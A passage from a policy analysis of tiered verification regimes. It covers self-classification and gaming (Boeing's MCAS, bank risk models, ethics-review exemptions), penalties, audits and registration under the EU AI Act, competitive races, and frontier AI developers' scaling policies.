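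Few people at the FAA were in a position to object to the redesign. On the day Boeing's managers approved it, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew either. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that FAA test pilots had learned of the change by the summer of 2016, but that knowledge of it within the agency was limited. It quotes a 2021 inspector general's report, which found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes and did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not listed it as one. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

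A 2013 meeting at Boeing provides some evidence of motive. Employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. A sixth way for a claimant to reach a lower tier is to present something new as a small change to something regulators have already accepted. An AI company could do the same by calling a new dosing recommendation an update to an old one.

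Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House committee found it difficult to tell whether Boeing's removal of MCAS from the manuals and its silence about test data were deceptive or just poor judgement. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general noted that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes. If so, enforcing the existing rules more strictly might not have changed the rating.

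After the crashes, Boeing had to do more analysis. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) lists the final MCAS fault trees among the documents the board required for the redesigned software. The board accepted Boeing's August 2020 integrated safety assessment as the response to that requirement.

### Researchers who decide whether they need ethics review

A test of university researchers had more encouraging results. In the United States, a university's ethics board reviews research on people, but federal rules exempt some low-risk research, such as many surveys. Between 2014 and 2017, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 research institutions, tested whether researchers could determine for themselves if a study was exempt.

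In the pilot described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, researchers at ten volunteer universities entered 542 studies into an automated questionnaire, which took less than 15 minutes on average. The universities' ethics boards independently classified the same studies. For the 264 studies that went all the way through the questionnaire, its answer matched the board's 81% of the time.

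The Association for Psychological Science suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% after adjusting for at least 10 cases in which the university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and up to 23 others in which the researcher misunderstood the exemption categories. The first adjustment seems fair, but the second is too generous, because misunderstandings are one of the main risks of letting people classify their own work. With only the first adjustment, agreement is about 85%.

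The 264 studies were also easier to classify than average. The questionnaire flagged roughly 30% of all the studies for closer review, because they involved children or prisoners, for example, or because a teacher wanted to study their own students. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that researchers had trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". It did not adequately screen for studies that linked sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, to identifiable people.

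An agreement rate also counts two different mistakes the same way. A questionnaire can exempt a study that needs review, or send a harmless study to the board. Only the first is under-classification, and it is much more likely to hurt someone. An 81% agreement rate could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which mistake was more common.

Researchers also had little to gain from slanting their answers, since an ethics board reviewed every study. The pilot is good evidence that most researchers can answer such questions correctly, but it does not show how they would answer if certain answers saved them weeks of waiting.

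The developers responded by leaving fewer decisions to researchers. The revised questionnaire asks the disqualifying questions first, which in one demonstration let a researcher learn in under four minutes that a project didn't qualify. The questionnaire also covers fewer kinds of research, explains the definitions more fully, and refers studies to the ethics board if they combine sensitive topics with identifiable data.

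Universities differ in how far they trust researchers' self-assessments. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) is unavailable if anyone on the research team has a related conflict of interest. This excludes some of the people with most to gain from a favourable answer, but the remaining researchers still have an incentive to avoid paperwork. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* lets researchers assess their own projects, but they cannot start the research until the compliance office has confirmed the exemption.

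### When claimants choose too high a tier

Some people ask for more review than they need. Around 2010, ethics officials at the University of Wisconsin–Madison realised that they were receiving too many projects that did not legally count as research on people, such as efforts to improve the quality of care. Submissions fell sharply after the university introduced a self-certification tool, according to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017). Many researchers had presumably submitted projects out of caution, since skipping a required review can get them into trouble and requesting a needless one only takes time. But the fall in submissions does not prove that everyone who stopped submitting was right to do so.

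The US bank whose estimates were 69% above the median may also have been cautious, since reporting more risk gave it no capital benefit. Prestige could also lead a company to choose a higher tier. The preservative company might ask for the top tier if it expected food manufacturers to pay more for a product that passed the strictest check, and AI developers might adopt a high safety level of their own partly to show how powerful a model is. None of the studies here measured prestige, so its importance is uncertain.

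Over-classification is usually less harmful than under-classification. But if a rule punishes every low rating that turns out to be wrong, claimants may send so many findings to the top tier that its reviewers have no time for the ones that belong there.

### Telling gaming from honest mistakes

A finding can end up in too low a tier because the claimant gamed the rules, made an honest mistake or had to apply vague criteria. An observer who sees only the rating can't tell which, but the three causes should produce different patterns across many ratings.

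| Cause | Expected pattern | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Ratings are too low, especially where a low rating saves most | German banks; US banks with less capital |
| Honest error | Mistakes in both directions, unrelated to the gain | Wide but mostly unsystematic differences among nine US banks |
| Vague criteria | Careful people interpret the same rule differently | 120 ethics cases with signs of confusion over definitions |

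The German study by Behn and colleagues separates these causes best. It compared estimates that affected capital with estimates that did not, checked both against actual defaults, and tested whether the error grew with the reward. Plosser and Santos compared different banks' estimates for the same loan and tested whether banks short of capital gave lower ones, but they did not check the estimates against defaults. The ethics pilot could reveal confusion but hardly detect gaming, because the answers had so little effect. The 737 MAX is a single case with no comparison group. The documents show that some employees wanted to avoid scrutiny, but Boeing might have chosen the same rating without that motive, since its assumptions were consistent with official guidance.

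Even in Germany, nobody observed the bankers' intentions. A modelling team whose managers welcome lower capital requirements may come to prefer optimistic assumptions without anyone deciding to deceive the regulator. This bias would follow the incentives as closely as fraud does, but audits and penalties aimed only at deliberate lies would miss it.

### When self-classification has been accurate

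Self-classification has been most accurate where claimants gained little from a low rating. German banks' estimates were about right on average when their capital requirements did not depend on them. The banks also had a reason to be accurate, because they had to satisfy a supervisor before they could use a model.

Self-classification has also worked better where outsiders could check the inputs. In the US data, the link between low capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which disclose more. Factual questions probably help for the same reason, since whether a study involves prisoners is easier to answer honestly, and harder to misstate, than whether its risk is minimal.

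Feedback is only a limited check on under-classification. German banks had to validate their models every year and correct them if defaults did not match their predictions, yet the new approach understated risk in all five years of the study. The gap between the two groups of loans shrank from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012. Boeing had much less feedback, because the dangerous failure was rare and the first clear sign of it in service came in October 2018, more than a year after the aircraft began carrying passengers.

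Claimants could therefore probably classify their own grammar corrections, lecture charts and minor lemmas, especially if the form contains factual questions such as whether anyone will give the substance to patients. But the preservative company's own rating would be weak evidence that its finding belongs in a low tier. A low rating would save the company a year, the number of people who might fall ill is its own guess, and any illness could take a long time to trace back to the preservative.

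## What keeps classification honest

The preservative company in the previous section could save a year of laboratory work by choosing too low a tier. Some companies would resist, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. To deter the others, a regulator has to make choosing too low a tier more expensive than choosing the right one.

### How large the penalty has to be

Whether under-classification pays depends on four quantities: the share *a* of low ratings that the regulator audits, the chance *q* that an audit detects a misclassification, the penalty *F*, and the amount *s* that the claimant saves by under-classifying. A claimant who cares only about money classifies honestly when

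*a* × *q* × *F* ≥ *s*

The left side is the average penalty for a dishonest claimant. Suppose the regulator audits 5% of low ratings and an audit detects 80% of misclassifications. A dishonest claimant then has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be 25 times the savings. If the claimant would save only the $20,000 cost of a check, the penalty has to be $500,000. If the claimant is also racing a rival, and the delay from the check would cost another $480,000, the savings rise to $500,000 and the penalty has to be $12.5 million.

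More frequent audits allow smaller penalties:

| Savings from a low rating | Penalty needed at 5% audited | At 25% audited | At 100% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| $500,000 | $12.5 million | $2.5 million | $625,000 |

These figures assume that a claimant who gets caught keeps the savings. If the audit comes before the finding's release, the claimant must also do the strict check, so the condition becomes *a* × *q* × (*F* + *s*) ≥ *s*. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty needed to deter the racing claimant falls only slightly, to $12 million. If the regulator audits everything, that penalty falls from $625,000 to $125,000.

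Under the AI Act, documentation and providing information cost roughly €8,000 for a high-risk system, according to a European Commission staff paper. If a provider saved only that much by wrongly exempting a system, the penalty would still have to be €200,000 at the 5% audit rate.

### What a small laboratory can pay

*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) models a similar problem in taxation and insurance, in which people know their own income and an authority can verify it only at a cost. The best policy combines random audits, the heaviest feasible penalty for a false report, and a reward for people whose audited reports are true. A heavy penalty lets the authority audit less often, and nobody in the model pays it because everyone reports honestly.

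Unlike income in that model, a finding's tier often depends on judgement, so some claimants would be penalised for honest mistakes. The model also assumes that audits always reveal the truth, but audits of findings can miss misclassifications. If they miss 20%, one in five dishonest claimants who are audited will pass and collect the reward, so the reward should be small. A reward that just compensates honest claimants for the time an audit takes may be about right.

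A regulator can't penalize a small laboratory by more than it can pay before going bankrupt. If that limit is $300,000, the regulator can deter the laboratory from skipping a $20,000 check by auditing about 8% of low ratings. But if a low rating would save the laboratory $500,000, no audit rate is high enough, because even if the regulator audited every low rating after release, the laboratory would pay only $240,000 in penalties on average.

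Lawmakers may set the limit lower still. The AI Act caps fines at either a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, and for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, extend this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. At 3% of turnover, for example, one of these companies with €50 million in sales would pay at most €1.5 million. National authorities must also consider whether a fine threatens a smaller company's survival.

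Such limits are humane, but a small company can still do a lot of harm. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against relying on company size to set safety duties. Headcount may be a poor guide to the possible harm, it says, because AI systems scale easily and act autonomously.

A regulator could instead take away a dishonest laboratory's right to use the lower tiers. For a laboratory that releases 100 routine findings a year, the extra checks would cost $2 million. This would strongly deter anyone who plans to stay in business, although the researchers could close the laboratory and open another. The penalty would also send 100 routine findings to the top tier, where they would take up reviewers' time.

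### Outside classifiers and strict defaults

The most direct safeguard is to have someone other than the claimant assign the tier. An outside classifier gains nothing from a low rating unless claimants choose and pay their own classifiers, in which case lenient ones will attract more business. A regulator could prevent this by assigning classifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

An outside classifier still depends on what the claimant discloses, as the FAA did when Boeing left MCAS off its list of significant changes. Staff time is another constraint. The hypothetical institute in the opening example had 1,000 expert hours for 1,000 findings and needed 800 of those hours to check the 40 dangerous findings. Classifying all 1,000 would take 250 hours even at 15 minutes each, and the institute had only 200 hours left.

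The EU has had a similar shortage of outside assessors under the AI Act. Countries were slow to designate them, so the July 2026 amendments allow, under certain conditions, bodies that already certify products under other EU laws to assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months before they need a separate designation.

With a strict default, a finding stays in the top tier until the claimant gives good evidence that it belongs lower. Missing information then counts against the claimant, who therefore has a reason to supply it. If the default covered every finding, however, reviewers would have to read thousands of requests for a lower tier. The default would be more manageable if it applied only when an error would be irreversible or when the claimant had left a factual question unanswered.

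Loose exemption rules can also weaken a strict default. The AI Act treats every use listed in Annex III as high-risk by default, but Article 6(3) lets providers exempt their own systems. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission must delete any of the exemption's four conditions if reliable evidence shows that it lets dangerous systems through. To do this, the Commission needs to know how providers use the exemption.

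### What random audits can detect

The chance that an audit detects a misclassification depends on how the claimant got the low rating. If the preservative company splits its claim into five minor results, an auditor who sees all five together can probably tell that they support one dangerous conclusion. But if the company states a narrow use and its sales staff promote a wider one a month later, an auditor who reads only the original form will find nothing wrong. Auditors should therefore check how people are using some findings a year or so after release.

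Guesses, such as the preservative company's estimate of how many people an error would make ill, are the hardest to audit. If audits detected only 20% of deliberately low estimates, the penalty needed to deter a company from using one to avoid a $20,000 check would be $2 million instead of $500,000. A regulator could audit estimates just below a threshold more often, but it should keep auditing the others at random, or companies will learn to aim a little lower.

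### The dispute over registering exempt AI systems

Publishing classifications lets many more people notice a bad one. A food manufacturer could look up the preservative finding, see that the company had classified it as a guide to further research, and ask why its sales staff were presenting it as proof of safety.

EU institutions argued over a safeguard of this kind in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption would still have to record their reasons but would no longer have to register the system in an EU database. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called registration a disproportionate burden on the grounds that exempt systems pose no significant risk.

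The staff paper estimated how much this would save. It started from 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed a third of them also develop it, the high-risk rules affect 10% of those developers, and 20% of the affected companies could use the exemption. This left 1,485 companies, each spending 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour, or €148,500 a year in total. The Commission expected the whole package to save at least €297 million, so registration accounted for no more than 0.05% of that. The assumptions are rough, but even if every affected developer used the exemption, the saving would be only about €740,000 a year.

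The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and saw no alternative policies that it could meaningfully compare.

The EDPB and EDPS opposed the change in January 2026. They argued that without registration, providers would be more likely to claim the exemption without examining whether it applied. A public entry lets customers investigate a system before they use it, and a provider with a weak case for the exemption risks its reputation. The entry also alerts authorities, who can then request the full assessment. The EDPB and EDPS considered a written assessment in the provider's own files insufficient, partly because people already interpreted the exemption differently, and they called the savings from dropping registration negligible.

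In its main argument, the Commission assumes that providers apply the exemption correctly. Correctly exempted systems pose little risk, but registration is meant to help people find the ones that were exempted wrongly. A better argument against registration is that authorities may lack the staff to read the entries and that providers can fill them with bland wording. Because registration costs so little, these problems are reasons to improve the entries or hire more staff.

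Member state governments, negotiating through the Council, sided with the data protection bodies. On 13 March they agreed a position (CDE Almería, *El Consejo acuerda una postura para simplificar las normas sobre inteligencia artificial*) that included restoring the registration duty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The provisional deal with the European Parliament on 7 May kept that duty (Council of the EU, *Timeline artificial intelligence*).

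Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, leaves both articles that require registration unchanged. According to its preamble, registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". In *Digital Omnibus On AI*, De Smedt (2026) cites the restored duty to register as one sign that simplification has limits.

But the Commission did get a shorter form. The regulation deletes two of the nine items that providers had to enter. One is the list of countries where the system is available. The other is a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, which is a more serious loss. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, but for software that summarises job applications, it might write only that the system does preparatory work. The public could no longer see why the provider thinks the summaries don't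 influence a manager who reads nothing else, and an authority would have to ask the provider for that explanation.

Even in this form, registration probably makes under-classification riskier, because an authority can draw a random sample from a list of exempt systems. If the list let it audit 5% of them instead of 1%, the penalty needed to offset savings of $500,000 would fall from $62.5 million to $12.5 million. The Commission could also see which condition providers use most and investigate whether it is too loose. Nobody can test these benefits yet, because the classification rules for Annex III uses don't apply until December 2027. But registration would cost €148,500 a year, so it would pay for itself if, about once every two years, it prevented a mistake as costly as the under-classified findings in the earlier worked example.

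A register of scientific findings would need more detail than the EU's, including each finding's tier, its stated use and any related findings from the same claimant. Companies would object to revealing their research plans, so the register might have to keep some fields private until release. It would also grow much faster, and many entries would go unread unless software compared them and flagged suspicious ones, such as five small claims that add up to a large one.

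### Liability for later harm

Liability makes the claimant pay for the harm a faulty finding causes, so the penalty rises with the harm and no regulator has to estimate it in advance. Suppose a finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would cause a $10 million loss, and a $20,000 check catches 80% of errors. A claimant liable for the whole loss can spend $20,000 to avoid $400,000 in expected losses, so nobody needs to force the claimant to choose the right tier.

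Even under full liability, a claimant racing a rival may skip the check. If the check also causes a delay that costs the claimant $480,000, skipping it becomes cheaper. But much of that loss is a gain for the rival who finishes first, so the check may still be worthwhile for society.

Victims must also be able to trace the harm to the finding. If they could do so in fewer than one case in twenty, even the $20,000 check would cost more than it saved. Illness from a food preservative could easily be that hard to trace. A laboratory that can pay only $300,000 in damages would save just $12,000 on average by checking, so it would skip the check too. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would have to cover the full loss and could insist on the check. But insurers base premiums on past claims, which don't exist for a new AI model.

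### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know that a rating is too low long before an auditor arrives, and legal protection against dismissal makes them more likely to say so. If audits alone have a 4% chance of catching a dishonest claimant, adding a 10% chance that an employee reports the misclassification and the regulator confirms it raises the overall chance of detection to 13.6%. The penalty needed to deter the racing claimant then falls from $12.5 million to about $3.7 million.

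Whistleblower protection works less well in a small team, where managers can guess who complained. Employees who own shares may also gain from the low rating. AI could make the problem worse by reducing the number of witnesses. If one scientist supervised agents that did the analysis, that scientist may be the only person who knows the rating is wrong. Requiring laboratories to keep the agents' logs would at least preserve the evidence for an auditor.

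### When the safeguards cost too much

In the earlier worked example, tiering saved $17.1 million across 1,000 findings compared with checking all of them strictly. Safeguards would cancel those savings if they cost $17,100 per finding, but registration and occasional audits should cost far less. If a strict check cost $2,500 instead of $20,000, however, tiering would save only $475 per finding, and a few hours of paperwork could easily cost more. Fields where strict checks take little effort, such as mathematics with formal proofs, therefore have little reason to spend money on checking classifications.

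Heavy penalties also discourage honest claimants from using the lower tier. Suppose a regulator sets the penalty at $12.5 million for everyone to deter claimants who are racing. A university with a routine finding would save only $20,000 by using the lower tier. If audits wrongly condemned more than 3.2% of honest low ratings, the university's average penalty would exceed its savings, and it would do better to request the strict check. With a penalty of $500,000, that error rate would have to exceed 80%. The penalty should therefore depend on how much the claimant stood to gain.

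Vague criteria make wrongful penalties more likely. The appliedAI Institute could not decide how to classify 40% of the business systems it examined, and an auditor and an honest provider could easily have disagreed about many of them.

Suppose fear of the penalty leads claimants to send a fifth of the 950 routine findings to the top tier. The top tier would then contain 240 findings instead of 50, and the extra checks would waste about $3.4 million. If reviewers can handle 50 findings a month, the queue would take almost five months to clear instead of one. The longer wait also makes a low rating more valuable to anyone in a race, so the penalty may no longer deter them from underrating their findings. Raising the penalty would frighten other honest claimants into the top tier and lengthen the queue again.

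A regulator can reduce this fear by offering binding advice before a claimant files and by letting reviewers quickly move routine findings to a lower tier. It can also reserve the full penalty for claimants who withheld facts, and require only the strict check from those who disclosed all the relevant facts but misjudged the tier.

This leniency would let some biased estimates through, because a claimant can disclose every fact and still guess low each time. To catch this, the regulator could compare the claimant's estimates across many findings with those of outside experts. A claimant whose estimates were consistently too low would have to use the experts' figures from then on, even if nobody could prove intent to deceive.

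## Whether tiered standards hold under competition

Keeping a claimant honest takes a larger penalty when the claimant could lose a race. Competition can also weaken the rules if laboratories ignore them or persuade a regulator to relax them. Tiering delays only a few findings, so how much it relieves this pressure depends on how much those findings are worth.

### A race between two laboratories

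Laboratories A and B are about to finish the same piece of work, which will bring in a total of $1 million in sales, grants and credit. If one publishes first, it gets $700,000 and the other gets $300,000. If they publish together, each gets $500,000. A strict check takes six weeks and costs $20,000. The finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, and publishing an error would cost a laboratory $1 million in refunds and lost reputation. The check catches 80% of errors, so it cuts the expected loss from errors from $50,000 to $10,000.

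| Average gain for A | B checks | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | $470,000 | $270,000 |
| A skips the check | $650,000 | $450,000 |

Laboratories A and B each do better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and get $450,000 each, although they would get $470,000 each if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any harm to other people, so the public loses more than the laboratories do.

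Laboratory A has less reason to skip the check when the race is unlikely to be close, because the delay matters only in a close race. If the two laboratories could finish up to a year apart in either order, with every gap equally likely, A would lose first place in about 6% of races by waiting six weeks. The delay would then cost A about $23,000 on average, only slightly more than the $20,000 that A gains from the check after paying for it.

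Finishing second may also have value. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to publish protein structures and found that the winners got more attention but not all of the rewards. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish. In the example, if first place were worth less than $520,000, checking would pay off regardless of what B did.

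Laboratories that race repeatedly can also retaliate. If B responds to one skipped check by never checking again, A gains $180,000 once and loses $20,000 in every later race. A then benefits from continuing to check only if each race has at least a 90% chance of leading to another like it. B must also be able to find out that A skipped the check, which is hard if the only evidence is in A's private records.

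### What a two-day average delay changes

A strict check takes six weeks, so requiring one for only 5% of findings, rather than all of them, cuts the average delay from six weeks to about two days. Over 100 races like the one above, a laboratory that skipped every required check while its rival complied would gain $18 million without tiers and $900,000 with them. An unhappy customer, a few principled employees or a modest fine could outweigh $900,000 much more easily than $18 million.

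The average matters when a laboratory decides about the regime as a whole, such as whether to join it or lobby against it. It matters much less to a scientist with one finding in the top tier and a rival close behind, because that finding still has to wait six weeks and skipping the check is still worth $180,000. Tiering can therefore make a regime more acceptable without making anyone more willing to comply when a check is required.

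The top tier may also contain the most valuable findings. Suppose the five findings that need strict checks account for 60% of the $100 million at stake in the 100 races, or $12 million each. Weighted by value, the average delay is then 25 days instead of two. Skipping those five checks is worth $11.9 million, so tiering removes only about a third of the original incentive to skip checks. Retaliation also works less well, since A would need a 99% chance of another equally valuable race to be better off checking.

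Which side is right depends largely on how closely a finding's danger correlates with its value. A promising drug target is valuable and could cause harm if wrong. A proof of a famous conjecture is also valuable, but an error in it may endanger nobody, and a computer can check it quickly if it is in a formal language. A wrong safety limit for an obscure pollutant could injure many people, though setting the limit would do little for anyone's career. The two-day figure is a fair guide to the pressure if the top tier consists mostly of findings like the safety limit, but the objection is much stronger if it consists mostly of drug targets.

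### Evidence from races in structural biology

The best evidence for the objection comes from Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which each structure comes with objective measures of how well the model fits the experimental data. To estimate each project's potential, they predicted how many citations the structure would receive, using facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

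Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public funding that rewards covering many kinds of protein and care less about being first. Quality fell less steeply with potential in those groups, which suggests that racing caused much of the decline in ordinary laboratories.

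They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine a likely rival expected to finish a project in 11 months, while those without one expected to take 17. But the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks, with a drop of 5% to 10% for more demanding checks such as repeating the main experiment. Competition seems to have shortened the work much more than it reduced recognised checks, although scientists may be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip one.

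These results support the objection only in part. Potential means expected citations, which are a poor measure of how much harm an error could do. Nobody required the scientists to run any particular check, so the study does not show that a mandatory one would fail under competition. Structural biology is also unusual. When Hill and Stein surveyed more than 8,000 researchers across several fields, researchers in every field shortened projects when they expected rivals, but a project's importance raised expected competition most in structural biology. They suggest that importance attracts competition where everyone can see which unsolved problems matter.

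Rushing probably did the most damage to the more dangerous uses. A rough structure can be enough to work out what a protein does, but drug design needs a precise one, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed a proposed threshold for resolution. Later teams usually produced better versions, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A later correction comes too late, though, when a finding has already led to an irreversible decision.

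### Three ways for a strict tier to give way

A regulator under pressure can abolish a strict tier, move its boundary so that fewer findings fall into it, or keep the rule but delay or neglect enforcing it. For the food preservative, the regulator could drop the requirement for a year-long study. It could raise the loss at which the study becomes compulsory from $500,000 to $5 million. Or it could announce that the requirement starts in three years, or never ask to see a study.

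Tiered standards can weaken through abolition, boundary changes or neglect. Abolition is the easiest to notice and oppose. A boundary change can look like a technical correction, and sometimes it is one, because boundaries should move when checks get cheaper or evidence about risk improves. Neglect may leave no public record. A regime can therefore keep all its tiers for decades while requiring less and less checking.

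### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU delayed the strictest duties it imposes on AI systems that are legal to sell. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, sixteen months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that the EU did not suspend the bans or the duties on general-purpose models, and most transparency duties still applied from August 2026.

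This pattern fits the objection, since competitive pressure seems to have affected the strict tier while lighter duties stayed in place. But it also fits the official explanation that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities were late. The European Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, but none had appeared when the EU changed the dates. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late, and several countries had yet to name an enforcement body, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

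Companies could have complied without the standards, but compliance would have been more expensive and less certain. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the law, while a company without one has to work out what the law requires and hope that the authorities agree. The EU had to choose whether companies or the public should bear the consequences of the delay, and worries about competitiveness probably influenced that choice.

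Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes, which politicians presented as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, mostly provided more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would presumably have welcomed a real relaxation, so this criticism is fairly good evidence that the duties remain largely intact. The European Parliament, which approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, also said that they preserved the Act's risk-based approach.

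The European Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law sets fixed dates instead. A fixed date prevents an endless delay if the standards never arrive. It also means that the duties will not apply until December 2027, even if every standard is ready sooner.

Missing standards seem to explain most of the delay, while the wish to lighten the burden on companies better explains some changes to the tier's boundary. The same law narrowed the definition of a safety component and took machinery out of the part of the Act where most high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. If it does, machines will keep a similar level of protection. If the standards are ready in late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again,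 concern about competitiveness will be the more likely reason.

A temporary delay can have permanent effects. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Launching in November 2027 could therefore be much cheaper than launching in January 2028. Rules for scientific findings could create a similar incentive to rush if they exempted everything published before they took effect.

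Tiered requirements would invite postponement if they demanded replication in a field with no agreed standard for replicating a result. It would be safer to name a fallback in advance, such as review by two outside experts, that claimants would have to use until a better check existed.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Companies that build the most capable AI models are closer to laboratories A and B, because many of their safety rules are voluntary and no single regulator makes them all wait. These companies sort models by dangerous capabilities, whereas a regime for findings would sort individual claims. A company's best model is often both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so these companies are a hard test for tiering.

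In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time required ASL-3 safeguards before the release of any model that had crossed the relevant threshold. Under a cautious verification regime, a claimant who is unsure which level applies should likewise choose the stricter one.

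Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026), records that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. The company reasoned that the main danger came from many people misusing an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but the level kept its name and threshold while covering fewer attackers, so anyone who looked only at the level would have missed the change.

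A much larger revision followed in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful developer paused while others carried on. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it changed the commitment in anticipation of a race.

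Anthropic has kept the tier it already uses, and still plans to maintain ASL-3 protections or better for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. But it considers lists of required controls too rigid for future levels, and dropped them before any of its models had to meet them. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

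Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, even if that requires a delay. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but may not delay development or release in the meantime.

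None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when skipping a check is most tempting. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, AI progress at a steady overall pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the new wording better states what it always meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

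On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, although it did not think its newest released model qualified, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A company looking only to avoid scrutiny would probably have waited. Still, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

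At the end of the month Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a clear case of a company becoming stricter during a race, but it is too recent to show how long a pause can last while rivals keep releasing models.

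Anthropic has also applied strict rules to only part of a product. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Similarly, anyone might be allowed to use a finding for teaching, while a company would have to check it again before relying on it in a medicine. This approach avoids delaying every use, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version acknowledges that its safeguards would continue to block some harmless requests.

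### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

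The conditions restrict OpenAI's use of the clause, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders see when OpenAI used it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first and third conditions. If several developers had similar clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their safeguards, even if each stayed somewhat stricter than the careless developer. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards creates pressure to strengthen them instead, though it covers only safeguards Anthropic could adopt at similar cost.

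In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a separate document that applies parts of it to legal requirements in California and the EU. Those laws may eventually set a minimum that applies regardless of what competitors do. Voluntary commitments above that minimum remain easier to revise.

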